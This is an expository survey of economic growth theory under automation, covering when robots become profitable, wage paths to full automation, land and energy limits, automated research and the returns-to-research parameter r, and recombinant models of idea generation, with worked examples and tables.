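Even very expensive robots could eventually pay for themselves, because rising wages make them more attractive. Suppose people can invest either in equipment for workers to use or in robots that cost c each and do one worker's job. Let κ be capital's share of income. An extra dollar of equipment adds κ/K of total output. A dollar spent on robots buys 1/c of a worker, and adds (1 − κ)/(cL) of total output. Robots are the better investment once

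K/L > c κ/(1 − κ)

If κ is one third, a robot that could do everything a worker does is worth building when capital per worker exceeds half the robot's cost. Erdil and Besiroglu use figures of $70 trillion for the American capital stock and 165 million for the workforce, which gives about $424,000 per worker. Such a robot would therefore be worth building at any cost below about $850,000. If it cost $10 million, capital per worker would have to reach $5 million, which would take about 125 years at 2 percent growth a year.

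Nobody builds robots before the threshold, so until then the technology has no effect on output, like the unused factories in Hansen and Prescott's model. Growth does not jump at the threshold, because a robot at first earns the same return as other equipment. After that, the return to capital rises with technology instead of staying constant. If technology improves by 1.3 percent a year, the return takes about 50 years to double. A sudden acceleration would require a sudden fall in the cost of robots. If robots were already in use and their cost fell to an eighth, for example, the return to capital would quadruple.

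Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all human work can be built, however expensive they are, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. But wages have to keep rising until then. If ideas get harder to find and the research workforce stops growing, progress slows and the machines could take centuries longer to become profitable.

The argument goes back to Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), in which falling computer prices lead computers to replace workers. At first computers are too expensive to replace people, so they only assist them, and wages rise with output per person. Once a computer can do a job for less than a person's wage, the two compete, and wages fall as fast as computer prices.

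In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years. They fall by about 29 percent a year, or about 35 percent as the continuous rate used in the growth formula. While computers only assist people, their exponent in production is 0.02, so falling prices add 0.7 percentage points to growth. Once computers also take over labour's exponent of 0.25, falling prices add 9.4 points. General technology adds another point, and reinvestment multiplies the total by a little over four.

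| Use of computers | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| Assist people | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Replace most labour, leaving an exponent of 0.05 for people | 31% | 27 months |
| Replace all labour | 45% | 18 months |

If prices instead halve every two and a half years, growth in the last case is 37 percent. The result is therefore not very sensitive to the exact rate, but it does require prices to keep falling this fast indefinitely. The switch could also be quick. Hanson considers a case in which people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. Computers could then go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years, provided output per person grew by 22 percent a year over that period.

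### The path to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens on the way to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do more complex tasks each year. Each automated task gets K/f units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − f) units of labour. A unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital as long as labour is the scarcer of the two, that is, while

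K/L > f/(1 − f)

When there are more workers than the human-only tasks need, some of them have to do the same tasks as machines, and wages fall to the rental rate of a machine. Output is then A(K + L), as under full substitution, even though some tasks still require people. In the calibrated model, machines initially do 61 percent of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. Without further investment, labour would stop being scarce once machines did 82 percent of tasks. Investment raises that threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation.

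| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year | Keep rising |
| Full automation in 20 years | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | None after year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink quickly, then slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 percent a year under business as usual and eventually by 18 percent a year in both full-automation scenarios. In those scenarios, the parameter values imply that wages end up 64 percent below their starting level.

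Growth can reach 18 percent a year without full automation. In Korinek and Suh's long-run formula, wages grow twice as fast as the share of tasks done by humans shrinks, as long as investment keeps up, so a 1 percent annual decline in the share produces 2 percent growth. If the share shrinks by 9 percent a year, wages and output both grow by 18 percent. If it shrinks faster than that, investment falls behind, and wage growth drops to zero when the decline reaches 18 percent a year.

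The 18 percent growth figure depends heavily on the assumption that a machine produces half its own cost each year. If it produced 30 percent, growth would be 8 percent. Nobody can measure this rate yet for machines that replace labour completely. Similarly, Trammell and Korinek point out that the same economic data are compatible with very different wages after full automation.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models growth in an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, does not. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, because its price would otherwise rise without limit. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only where they cost less than the computing needed to replace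 them. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, with no other technological progress, and labour's share of income falls to zero. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. If computers have to be built out of current output, the growth of computing power again depends on how much people invest and how much each computer produces.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before if skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If total wages fell below that level, workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing as they used to. This result is compatible with the 64 percent fall in Korinek and Suh's model because the starting points differ. Restrepo's workers start without computers, while Korinek and Suh's already work with machines, whose owners then gain a more profitable use for them. In Korinek and Suh's model,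 workers without machines earn the same wage as workers after full automation. The proof therefore does not guarantee that wages would stay above their present level.

How suddenly production changes depends on whether the software or the computers to run it arrive first. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually as they acquire more, whereas if it is plentiful, each new capability spreads at once. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the American workforce, which suggests a gradual start. But that capacity is growing quickly, so a later breakthrough in software would have a more abrupt effect.

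### Whether people would keep saving

People made rich by machines might prefer to spend their income rather than invest it. In Korinek and Suh's model, 18 percent growth requires people to invest 56 percent of output. If they invested 25 percent, the economy would grow by only 2.5 percent a year.

Economists usually answer with the Euler equation, which describes someone who cannot gain by moving a little consumption from one year to another:

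consumption growth = (A − d − ρ) / η

The return on a machine after wear is A − d, ρ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a return of 40 percent, ρ at 4 percent and η at 2, people choose to save enough for their consumption to grow by 18 percent a year. If η is 10, they choose growth of 3.6 percent a year.

If machines keep improving, the return rises without limit while ρ and η stay the same. People then want their consumption to grow faster and faster, which is possible only if they keep investing. A high η slows this acceleration but doesn't stop it. With η at 10, doubling A raises consumption growth from 3.6 to 8.6 percent. Trammell and Korinek show that growth would stop accelerating only if η rose without limit, and fast enough, as people got richer.

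This answers the claim that saving must eventually end the acceleration, but gives little idea of how much people would save in the first decades. Saving also depends on who owns the machines. People who live mainly on capital income currently save more than people who live on wages, so a shift of income towards capital could raise saving, but saving could fall if impatient retirees owned most of the machines. No country has experience of how people save when they can earn 40 percent a year on ordinary investments.

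### Land, energy and materials

Machines also need land and natural resources, which investment cannot multiply in the same way. Let v be the share of income that goes to such a fixed input, here called land. Once machines do all the work,

output = A K^(1−v) × land^v

In the long run capital grows as fast as output, and land does not grow. Output growth therefore equals g + (1 − v) times output growth, which gives

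output growth = g / v

Trammell and Korinek take land's share to be 5 percent. Before automation, capital receives 33 percent of income and labour and land receive 67 percent, so growth is g/0.67. After automation, capital's share is 95 percent and growth is g/0.05, about 13 times as high. An economy that used to grow by 2 percent a year would grow by 27 percent. With land in the model, growth is exponential rather than double-exponential, but its rate is still very high.

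That rate is sensitive to land's share. If that share, v, were 10 percent, growth would be 13 percent, and at 20 percent it would be 7 percent. The economy may also take a long time to reach that rate. Suppose that each year a machine at first produces a third of its cost, people invest a quarter of output and 5 percent of machines wear out. Growth starts at 4.5 percent and is only about 16 percent after a century.

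The formula assumes that σ between land and machines is 1, which keeps land's share of income constant. If σ is below 1, that share rises towards 100 percent and growth from adding machines eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is near. Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, with no clear upward trend, and people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu put the energy ratio at about one thousandth, and note that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

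If resource use rose in step with output at 30 percent a year, a thousandfold margin in energy would last 26 years and a five-thousandfold margin 32 years, so the difference between the two estimates hardly matters. Land would run out after 16 years, and collecting solar energy would use some of it. Better efficiency would extend these periods. Resource limits therefore allow a couple of decades of very fast growth, though today's low resource prices are weak evidence about an economy 70 times as large.

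Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier result when they give a fixed input 10 percent of income and let people's tasks shrink by the usual 1 percent a year. Wages peak after about ten years, labour stops being scarce after 25, and growth eventually ends. Their model holds A constant, so g is zero and so is g/v. When land is in fixed supply, machines that can do all the work of production multiply the effect of technological progress, but growth still ends if that progress stops.

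## Machines that replace researchers

Machines might also do the research that improves technology. Better technology would raise output, people would invest some of the extra output in more machines, and those machines would improve technology further. Kremer's farming economy had the same loop, with people in place of machines. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone would probably raise long-run growth less than automating production would, but it could have a far more explosive effect, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

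### From ideas to machines and back

Suppose production still needs people, so that output is proportional to A L, the number of workers times their effectiveness. People invest a constant share of output, so the capital stock K is also proportional to A L. If machines can do everything researchers do, K replaces research labour in the ideas production function:

growth rate of A = δ K^λ A^(−β)

Substituting A L for K gives

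growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ A^(λ−β)

With a constant population, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r > 1. If λ is 1 and β is one half, growth is hyperbolic with p = 1.5, as in the first section's example. If λ is 1 and β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to a quarter.

The condition is weaker if extra capital also helps to produce goods. Let α now stand for capital's share of output (in Kremer's model it was land's share), with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labour:

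output = A K^α L^(1−α)

Since K is proportional to output, K^(1−α) is proportional to A when L is constant, so K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Better technology raises output directly, and then again through the capital that people build with the proceeds. The ideas production function becomes

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth now accelerates if λ/(1−α) > β, or equivalently, if r > 1 − α. If α is one third, r only has to exceed two thirds.

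However, A measures different things in the two cases. Doubling A doubles output when output is proportional to A L, but eventually multiplies it by 2.8 in the version with capital. The same invention therefore counts as a smaller improvement in A in the version with capital, which makes estimates of r lower. The weaker condition applies to estimates based on the productivity of capital and labour together.

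If machines also do all the work of production and land's share of income is 5 percent, r only has to exceed 0.05 for growth to be hyperbolic. The threshold therefore depends far more on how much of production machines can do than on any plausible uncertainty about α today.

### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite, as in double-exponential growth. A Type II explosion is hyperbolic growth. They read the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity around 2045 as Type I and the writer Vernor Vinge's as Type II.

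Their example of a Type I explosion is an economy where machines do all the work of production while technology improves at a constant rate, the double-exponential case from the previous section. They obtain a Type II explosion by automating research instead. The calculation above assumed that capital keeps up with output, but capital takes time to accumulate, and their proof allows for this. With λ = 1, and with units chosen to remove the constants,

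growth rate of A = K A^(−β)

growth rate of K = A/K

The product of the two growth rates is A^(1−β), because K cancels. If β is below 1, technology must eventually grow faster than capital. If the two grew at the same rate, A/K would be constant and capital would grow steadily, but the equation for A would then make technology accelerate. Once technology grows faster than capital, the square of its growth rate is greater than the product of the two rates, so its growth rate is greater than A^((1−β)/2). A growth rate that rises with any positive power of A produces hyperbolic growth, so slow accumulation of capital can delay the explosion but not prevent it. This result does not answer Ord's objection about delays, because in these equations each new machine starts doing research immediately.

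An explosion does not even require full automation if σ between tasks is 1. Let f be the share of research tasks that machines do. Capital's exponent in the ideas production function is then λf, and growth is hyperbolic if

f r > 1 − α

If λ is 1, β is one half and machines do half of the tasks in both research and production, the left side is 1 and the right side is one half, so growth explodes. If r is one third, machines would have to do more, for example 80 percent of production tasks and over 60 percent of research tasks. Charles Jones now notes in the margin of the paper that the last step of the original proof was wrong. He credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

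Aghion and colleagues also consider an AI that improves only its own intelligence. In the equations, its intelligence could become infinite with little direct effect on output, because production also needs physical work. For output to explode too, the AI would have to rapidly invent better ways to do that work. Natural laws limit some of those improvements. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics limits the efficiency of power plants.

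### Measuring the returns to research

Everything so far depends on r. The best-known estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. To measure research input, they divided American spending on intellectual property products by the wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, the "effective number of researchers", is the number of graduates the money could have hired. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, report that this number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or declining.

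A 23-fold increase in research input over eight decades is about 4 percent a year. When growth is steady, technology grows r times as fast as research input. Trammell and Korinek take Bloom and colleagues' estimate of r to be about one third, which would imply technology growth of about 1.3 percent a year. An r of one third is well below both thresholds, 1 and two thirds, so automating research alone would not cause growth to explode.

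Replacing researchers with machines would still raise steady growth if the population were growing. The formulas in the first section give technology growth of rn, or n/3, while people do the research, and rn/(1 − r), or n/2, once machines do it. If population grew by 1 percent a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. If population stopped growing, technology growth would eventually slow towards zero in either case.

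Ekerdt and Wu argue that one third is too low because the average ability of researchers has fallen. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, those who joined later would have been less able on average. This would explain part of the apparent decline in research productivity, and that part of the decline would end once the share stopped rising.

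To test this, they used surveys that follow individual graduates' earnings. People who left research earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to the margin are less able than the average. They estimate that average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. They also cite a study of Denmark, where the average IQ of new PhD students fell substantially after the number of PhD places increased.

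Correcting for falling ability raises the long-run growth that their model predicts by a factor of 1.85. Trammell and Korinek put the corresponding value of r at about three fifths. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because the correction infers research ability from earnings and assumes a distribution of ability to reach back to 1960. The surveys of researchers' earnings began only in 1992.

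The difference between one third and three fifths matters a great deal when r is close to a threshold:

| Growth of technology | r = 1/3 | r = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 0.33 n | 0.6 n |
| Machines do the research, output proportional to A L | 0.5 n | 1.5 n |
| Machines do the research, α = 1/3 in production | 0.67 n | 6 n |

In the last case, r = 3/5 is just below the threshold of 2/3. If capital's share were 40 percent instead of a third, the threshold would be exactly 3/5. Economists cannot measure r precisely enough to tell whether it would be above or below such a threshold.

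### A boom before steady growth

Steady growth rates are of little use for predicting growth in the first decades after automation. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of people doing research worldwide, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The computing capacity of these chips had been doubling every ten months for six years. Spending on information-processing equipment is still below 2 percent of American GDP, so research input could grow much faster than output for some time.

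Suppose automation raises research input tenfold at once, and research input then grows in proportion to output. With a constant population, λ at 1 and β at 3, technological progress jumps from 1 percent to 10 percent a year. It slows to 3.3 percent after ten years and returns to 1 percent after 45, when technology is 3.2 times as advanced as at the start. This is a very large level effect. Trammell and Korinek add that the boom could lead to permanently faster growth if researchers invented machines that could do all the work of production while it lasted.

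The strength of the boom depends on the separate values of λ and β, but Bloom and colleagues' method identifies only their ratio. An r of one third is also consistent with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. Ten times as much research would then raise the growth rate by only 26 percent at first, though the gain would fade much more slowly.

Research may also be automated gradually. If σ between research tasks is below 1 and β is positive, a one-time increase in automation has only a level effect, because the tasks left to people hold back progress. Aghion and colleagues show that continuing automation can raise the long-run growth rate. Suppose σ is one half and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. A constant number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer tasks, so effective research grows by 2 percent a year. With λ at 1 and β at one half, technology grows by 4 percent a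 year.

But this works only if there are enough machines for the automated tasks. When β is 3, ideas get harder to find so quickly that output grows slowly, and so does the stock of machines. If automation outpaces the growth in machines, machines become the bottleneck, and the growth rate cannot settle above n/2, the same rate as under full automation of research.

### Would machines face the same returns?

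All these estimates of r are based on research by people. For machines, λ could be higher. Adding human researchers means adding separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can also go into a larger system that works on a problem as a whole. But many copies of one AI model might try the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower λ.

Copying also avoids the fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe, since a laboratory can run as many copies of its best model as it can afford. This is a reason to use their higher estimate of r for automated research. In some fields, r may be even higher. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates above 1 for chips and software.

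The effect on β depends on why ideas get harder to find. Ideas may get harder to find partly because each generation of researchers has to learn more before contributing anything new. An AI would largely escape this problem if it could master much more of existing knowledge than a person can. But Aghion and colleagues point out that if the easiest discoveries in a field come first, machines will face the same shortage of easy discoveries as people.

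Machines may also need information that comes from making and using products. Many improvements come from this experience, which grows with the economy and which more computing power cannot provide. If research needs it and σ between it and computing power is below 1, even a very large number of capable AI researchers would eventually run short of it. Progress would then depend on output, as in the equations above, even in fields where AI could quickly multiply its own research effort.

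### Research that extra researchers cannot speed up

In fully endogenous models, a constant research effort can sustain growth. If that is right, something other than ideas getting harder to find must explain why a large increase in the number of researchers has not produced faster growth. The same factor might also prevent a large increase in machine researchers from speeding up growth.

A larger market may pay for more solutions to the same problem without improving any one of them faster. *Growth without Scale Effects* (Young, 1998) opens with an example from Seabury Gilfillan, who studied invention in the 1930s. James Watt invented a mechanism to guide a piston rod, and Gilfillan found 20 ways of doing the same thing in a book from 1901.

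In Young's model, a firm chooses how much better to make its product than the previous version. If the new product is q times as good, the labour needed to develop it is proportional to e^(μq), where μ is a constant. Firms increase q until a further 1 percent of quality would raise the development cost by the same percentage as it raises sales. With σ for the elasticity of substitution between products, this gives

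q = (σ − 1)/μ

Population does not appear in this equation. If σ is 4 and μ is 2.5, every product improves by 20 percent per period. Doubling the population doubles the number of products and leaves sales per product unchanged, so no firm has a reason to aim for a larger improvement. The greater variety raises the level of income per person, by 26 percent in this example, but not its growth rate.

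The labour needed to develop a product also rises steeply with the size of the improvement. With the same numbers, doubling a product's quality in one period takes 7.4 times as much labour as improving it by 20 percent, and making it ten times as good takes 3.6 billion times as much. The growth rate has no absolute maximum in Young's equation, but adding researchers to a product raises the rate so slowly that assuming a maximum is a good approximation.

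Trammell and Korinek consider how automation would affect growth if there were a maximum growth rate, perhaps because experiments take time and must be done in sequence. With a constant population of human researchers, growth might be below this maximum, and automation would bring it closer. But growth could keep accelerating only if better technology raised the maximum, for instance by making experiments faster. Nobody knows how strong that effect would be.

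### Inventions that do not last long enough to pay

Creative destruction may also limit growth, because innovators expect their profits to end sooner when innovation speeds up.

Suppose an innovation costs 4 to develop, earns a profit of 1 a year until a better one replaces it, and has to give investors a return of 5 percent a year. Firms will enter until innovations arrive once every five years on average, because expected profits would not cover the cost if they arrived any faster. If each innovation is a 10 percent improvement, productivity grows by 1.9 percent a year. Machines that do the same research at the same cost do not change this growth rate, no matter how many the economy could build. If the machines halve the cost, an innovation arrives every 2.2 years on average and growth rises to 4.3 percent, where it stays unless research keeps getting cheaper relative to profits.

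Many models of this kind already treat capital as the only input to research, yet they produce steady growth. Trammell and Korinek take this to suggest that automating research might not raise growth, because the incentive to innovate, rather than a shortage of researchers, limits it.

Aghion and colleagues go further, with a model in which innovation has two stages: a new general-purpose technology appears, and then people do the research needed to put it to use. They conclude that if AI made new technologies appear instantly, human researchers would give up and growth would stop, but their equations do not support this. Even if the next technology is available at once, it cannot replace the current product until people have done the second-stage research, so innovators still earn profits in the meantime. As the first stage becomes instant, the equations become those of an ordinary model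 of creative destruction, where research continues and growth is positive. Speeding up the first stage does still reduce the amount of human research in the model. Aghion and colleagues also note that growth could become explosive again if machines did both stages.

### The enormous gains from having fewer products

Most of the later fully endogenous models, including Peretto's, combine creative destruction or similar incentives with Young's idea that a larger population develops more products. Unlike Young's model, they do not assume that the costs of research on each product rise so steeply. Trammell objects that an economy could then grow much faster by concentrating on fewer products.

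For example, suppose 100 researchers work on 100 products, and each product improves by 2 percent a year for every researcher working on it. Moving everyone to 50 of the products raises growth from 2 to 4 percent a year. If σ between products is 4, the loss of variety lowers income by about 21 percent, which the faster growth makes up in less than twelve years. After that, income stays higher than it would have been with all 100 products, and the economy can halve the number of products again.

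Trammell's *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as raising income about a hundredfold.

These models can avoid that conclusion by assuming, like Young, that returns to research on each product diminish severely. But Trammell considers this assumption empirically questionable. It also comes close to assuming the answer, because if extra researchers can hardly speed up progress on any product, that alone would explain why growth has not accelerated.

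The two ways out have different implications for AI. If returns do diminish that severely, automated research cannot make technology improve much faster, and growth would be at most double-exponential even if machines did everything. If they do not, the economy has always been wasting most of its research. Machine researchers that coordinated well enough to concentrate on a few products could then produce hyperbolic growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of generations ago. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most of the long decline in progress per researcher, though he worries that people who forecast the effects of AI rely too much on that view.

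### New products that reset the clock

Bloom and colleagues challenged fully endogenous models in a different way. If a constant number of researchers per product can sustain growth, as these models imply, then research on individual products should not become less productive. Bloom and colleagues found that it had become less productive in several fields.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, reply that this can be true of every product without being true of the economy as a whole. Film cameras developed from simple boxes into sophisticated single-lens reflex cameras, until little was left to improve. Digital cameras offered new problems to work on, such as sensors and image processing. In the paper's model, existing firms improve their products until they run out of ideas, and new firms whose products still have room for improvement replace them.

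They calibrate the model so that income per person grows by 2 percent a year when population grows by 1 percent. If population growth falls to zero, income growth falls only to 1.78 percent, whereas in Jones's model it would eventually fall to zero. This result illustrates what the model implies but isn't evidence for it, since they chose the parameters to produce 2 percent growth.

The result depends on two assumptions about new products. Their starting quality has to rise with the average quality of existing products. Otherwise, each new product would begin at the same low level, and the improvements made to earlier products would be lost. Inventing a new kind of product also has to take no more labour today than it did in the past. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues cite evidence that the cost of starting a firm rises with productivity, as one would expect if the labour required is constant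 and wages go up. But starting a firm is usually much easier than inventing something like the digital camera. If inventions of that kind get harder to find, keeping growth steady would require ever more research, as in Jones's model.

The model does not include automation, but its growth equation suggests what automation might do. Growth depends on the cost of inventing new products relative to the cost of improving existing ones. Subsidising improvements by 10 percent raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point, while subsidising new products by 10 percent lowers it by about 0.43 points, because more firms enter and divide the market. If machines made a one-time cut in the cost of both kinds of research by the same proportion, the number of products would increase but long-run growth would not change. The model also limits how fast any product can improve, which rules out an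 explosion from concentrating research on a few products. This limit was added after Trammell pointed out the problem of excess variety.

### The growth path in each theory

With r at either of its economy-wide estimates, one third or three fifths, most of the theories imply that automating research alone would not make growth hyperbolic, although for different reasons. Their predictions differ much more for an economy in which machines also do all of the production. The table leaves out limits on land and other resources.

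| Theory | Machines do the research, people still needed in production | Machines do everything |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find, r below the threshold | Possible boom, then steady growth that is faster than before, or a slowdown towards zero if population is constant | Hyperbolic |
| Ideas get harder to find, r at the threshold | Exponential, or double-exponential if population grows | Hyperbolic |
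| Ideas get harder to find, r above the threshold | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |
| Ideas do not get harder to find (Romer) | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |
| Maximum speed of progress (close to Young) | Steady, somewhat faster than before | Double-exponential |
| Creative destruction limits innovation | Steady, faster only if research becomes cheaper relative to profits | Double-exponential |
| New products reset the clock, with a maximum speed for each | Steady, unchanged if all research becomes cheaper equally | Double-exponential |
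| Machines coordinate on a few products, without severely diminishing returns | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |

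## How far ideas can build on ideas

Whether automated research leads to runaway growth depends largely on β, the exponent that measures how strongly past progress slows further progress. Economists usually infer β from decades of data on human researchers. Several models instead derive it from how people search for ideas, so economists can use them to study what would change if machines did the searching.

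### More combinations than anyone can test

New ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's press, for instance, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares invention to cross-pollinating plant varieties at a research station. Breeders can cross each new variety with all the existing ones, so the number of possible crosses grows faster than the number of varieties.

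Suppose researchers test every new pair of ideas once, and 1 percent of pairs yield a new idea. If they start with 50 ideas, ten of them new, the next three rounds yield about 4, 2 and 1 more, and invention dies out. If they start with 150, ten of them new, the next seven rounds yield 14, 23, 40, 82, 219, 915 and 9,009. Invention accelerates in the second case because each new idea can be paired with well over 100 others, so it leads to more than one further idea on average. If every round takes the same time, the number of ideas then grows double-exponentially.

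*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that two thousand years of income data have roughly this shape, a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion. In 2019, Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman proposed a version with random combinations as a possible explanation for the Industrial Revolution. But Kremer's feedback between population and invention produces a similar curve, so the resemblance is weak evidence for either model.

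Weitzman's main conclusion is that people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth, because there are always plenty of possibilities. In the example, the seventh round requires about 900,000 tests. If researchers can run only 2,000 tests a round, they find 20 ideas a round, however many untested pairs remain. The number of ideas therefore grows by 10 percent a round when there are 200 ideas and by 1 percent when there are 2,000. When testing is the limit in this way, λ and β in the ideas production function are both 1.

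Growth continues only if testing expands. Growth is exponential if each test uses a fixed amount of output, people devote a constant share of output to tests, and output is proportional to the number of ideas. Machines that reduced the output needed for each test would raise the growth rate, but the rate would keep rising only if that amount kept falling.

### The best of many draws

Most combinations of ideas are useless. The economist George Akerlof reportedly compared the useless ones to "chicken ice cream". In 1997 Samuel Kortum modelled research as a series of random draws from a distribution of possible ideas, where people use only the best idea found so far. After N draws, the chance that the next draw beats all earlier ones is about 1/N whatever the distribution, but the size of the improvement depends on how common very good ideas are.

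Suppose the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is e^(−x), which is called an exponential distribution. Among N draws, about N e^(−x) exceed x. The best draw lies roughly where this number equals 1, which gives

x = log N

using natural logarithms. (The average is higher by 0.58.) The best of a thousand draws averages 7.5, the best of a million 14.4 and the best of a billion 21.3. Each thousandfold increase in effort adds the same 6.9, so even an exponentially growing number of researchers produces only linear progress, and the percentage growth rate fades.

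Kortum obtained steady growth by assuming a Pareto distribution, in which exceptional ideas are much more common. The chance that quality exceeds x is x^(−a), and the best of N draws is roughly N^(1/a). With a = 3, each thousandfold increase in effort makes the best idea ten times as good. If each of R researchers makes one draw a year, N grows at the rate R/N, so

growth rate of A = (1/a) R/N = (1/a) R A^(−a)

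This is the ideas production function with λ = 1 and β = a. In Kortum's model, β therefore measures how rare exceptional ideas are.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that steady growth does not require a Pareto distribution if ideas are combinations. Each ingredient can be in a recipe or not, so M ingredients make 2^M recipes. With exponentially distributed quality, the best recipe is about

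log(2^M) = 0.69 M

Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and the best of them averages 7.5. With twenty ingredients there are about a million recipes and the best averages 14.4, and with forty there are 1.1 trillion and the best averages 28.3. Progress is proportional to the number of ingredients, so if that number grows exponentially, technology does too.

The table shows what happens under each distribution when the number of researchers grows exponentially. Exceptional ideas are rarest in the first row and most common in the last.

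| Distribution of quality | Researchers draw ideas one at a time | Researchers evaluate all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | Growth fades | Growth fades |
| Normal | Growth fades | Exponential |
| Exponential | Growth fades | Exponential |
| Lognormal | Growth fades | Double-exponential |
| Pareto | Exponential | Double-exponential |

The normal and lognormal distributions have very different implications, even though a lognormal variable is one whose logarithm is normal. In Kortum's model, each record-breaking idea is a large improvement, so steady growth requires only a constant flow of them, whereas in Jones's the improvements are small, so steady growth requires a growing flow. Nobody has measured the quality of all possible ideas, so Jones uses patents as indirect evidence.

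Kortum pointed out that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Part of the increase may come from changes in patent law, so Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. The number of these rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980. That increase favours Jones's model. However, the number was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980, even though the research workforce was growing.

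A more basic difficulty is that someone has to evaluate the recipes. Adding one ingredient to a set of forty creates another 1.1 trillion recipes. Jones answers that people can dismiss most bad combinations immediately, as chess grandmasters dismiss bad moves, and need to spend time only on the promising ones. This answer assumes away the limit that Weitzman considered most important. Jones also treats each recipe as an independent draw, although two recipes that differ by one ingredient are probably similar in quality.

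### More tests or better predictions

If exceptional ideas are rare, machines that only test more candidates add little. If the quality of ideas is exponentially distributed, going from a million tests to a billion improves the best idea by 48 percent, and going from a billion to a trillion improves it by 32 percent. Machines might do better by predicting which candidates are worth testing.

Suppose 100 of a million molecules would make a useful drug. Random search takes 10,000 tests per success. If an AI model ranks the molecules so that the top 1 percent include half of the useful ones, testing that group takes only 200 tests per success. But only one in 19,800 of the remaining molecules is useful, so further progress is slower than before the model was used. A single improvement in prediction therefore has a level effect. To raise growth permanently, prediction has to keep improving as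 the search gets harder.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, build this into the ideas production function. They assume that each researcher can draw on only A^(1−β) of the A existing ideas. With 10,000 ideas and β at one half, that is 100 ideas, or 1 percent of the total. A researcher can combine them in Z = 2^(A^(1−β)) ways and makes discoveries in proportion to

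(Z^θ − 1)/θ

where θ measures how well discoveries keep up with the number of combinations. As θ approaches zero, this expression becomes log Z, which is proportional to A^(1−β), and the ordinary ideas production function results.

In this model, tools that help researchers find relevant knowledge lower β and raise long-run growth. Tools that make discoveries a fixed percentage more frequent have only a level effect. Tools that raise θ could have a much larger effect. Suppose β is one half, the number of researchers is constant, and knowledge grows by 2 percent a year when there are 10,000 ideas:

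| Number of ideas | Growth rate, θ = 0 | Growth rate, θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 53,000 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 20% |

With θ at 0.01, growth slows for about a century and then accelerates hyperbolically. A long decline in research productivity is therefore compatible with a later growth explosion.

Agrawal and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that θ falls to zero as knowledge grows, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search method. In *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), they acknowledge that it is "trivial to produce explosive growth rates" in such models and deliberately consider only steady growth. They thus assume steady growth, but they also offer no evidence that θ would stay positive.

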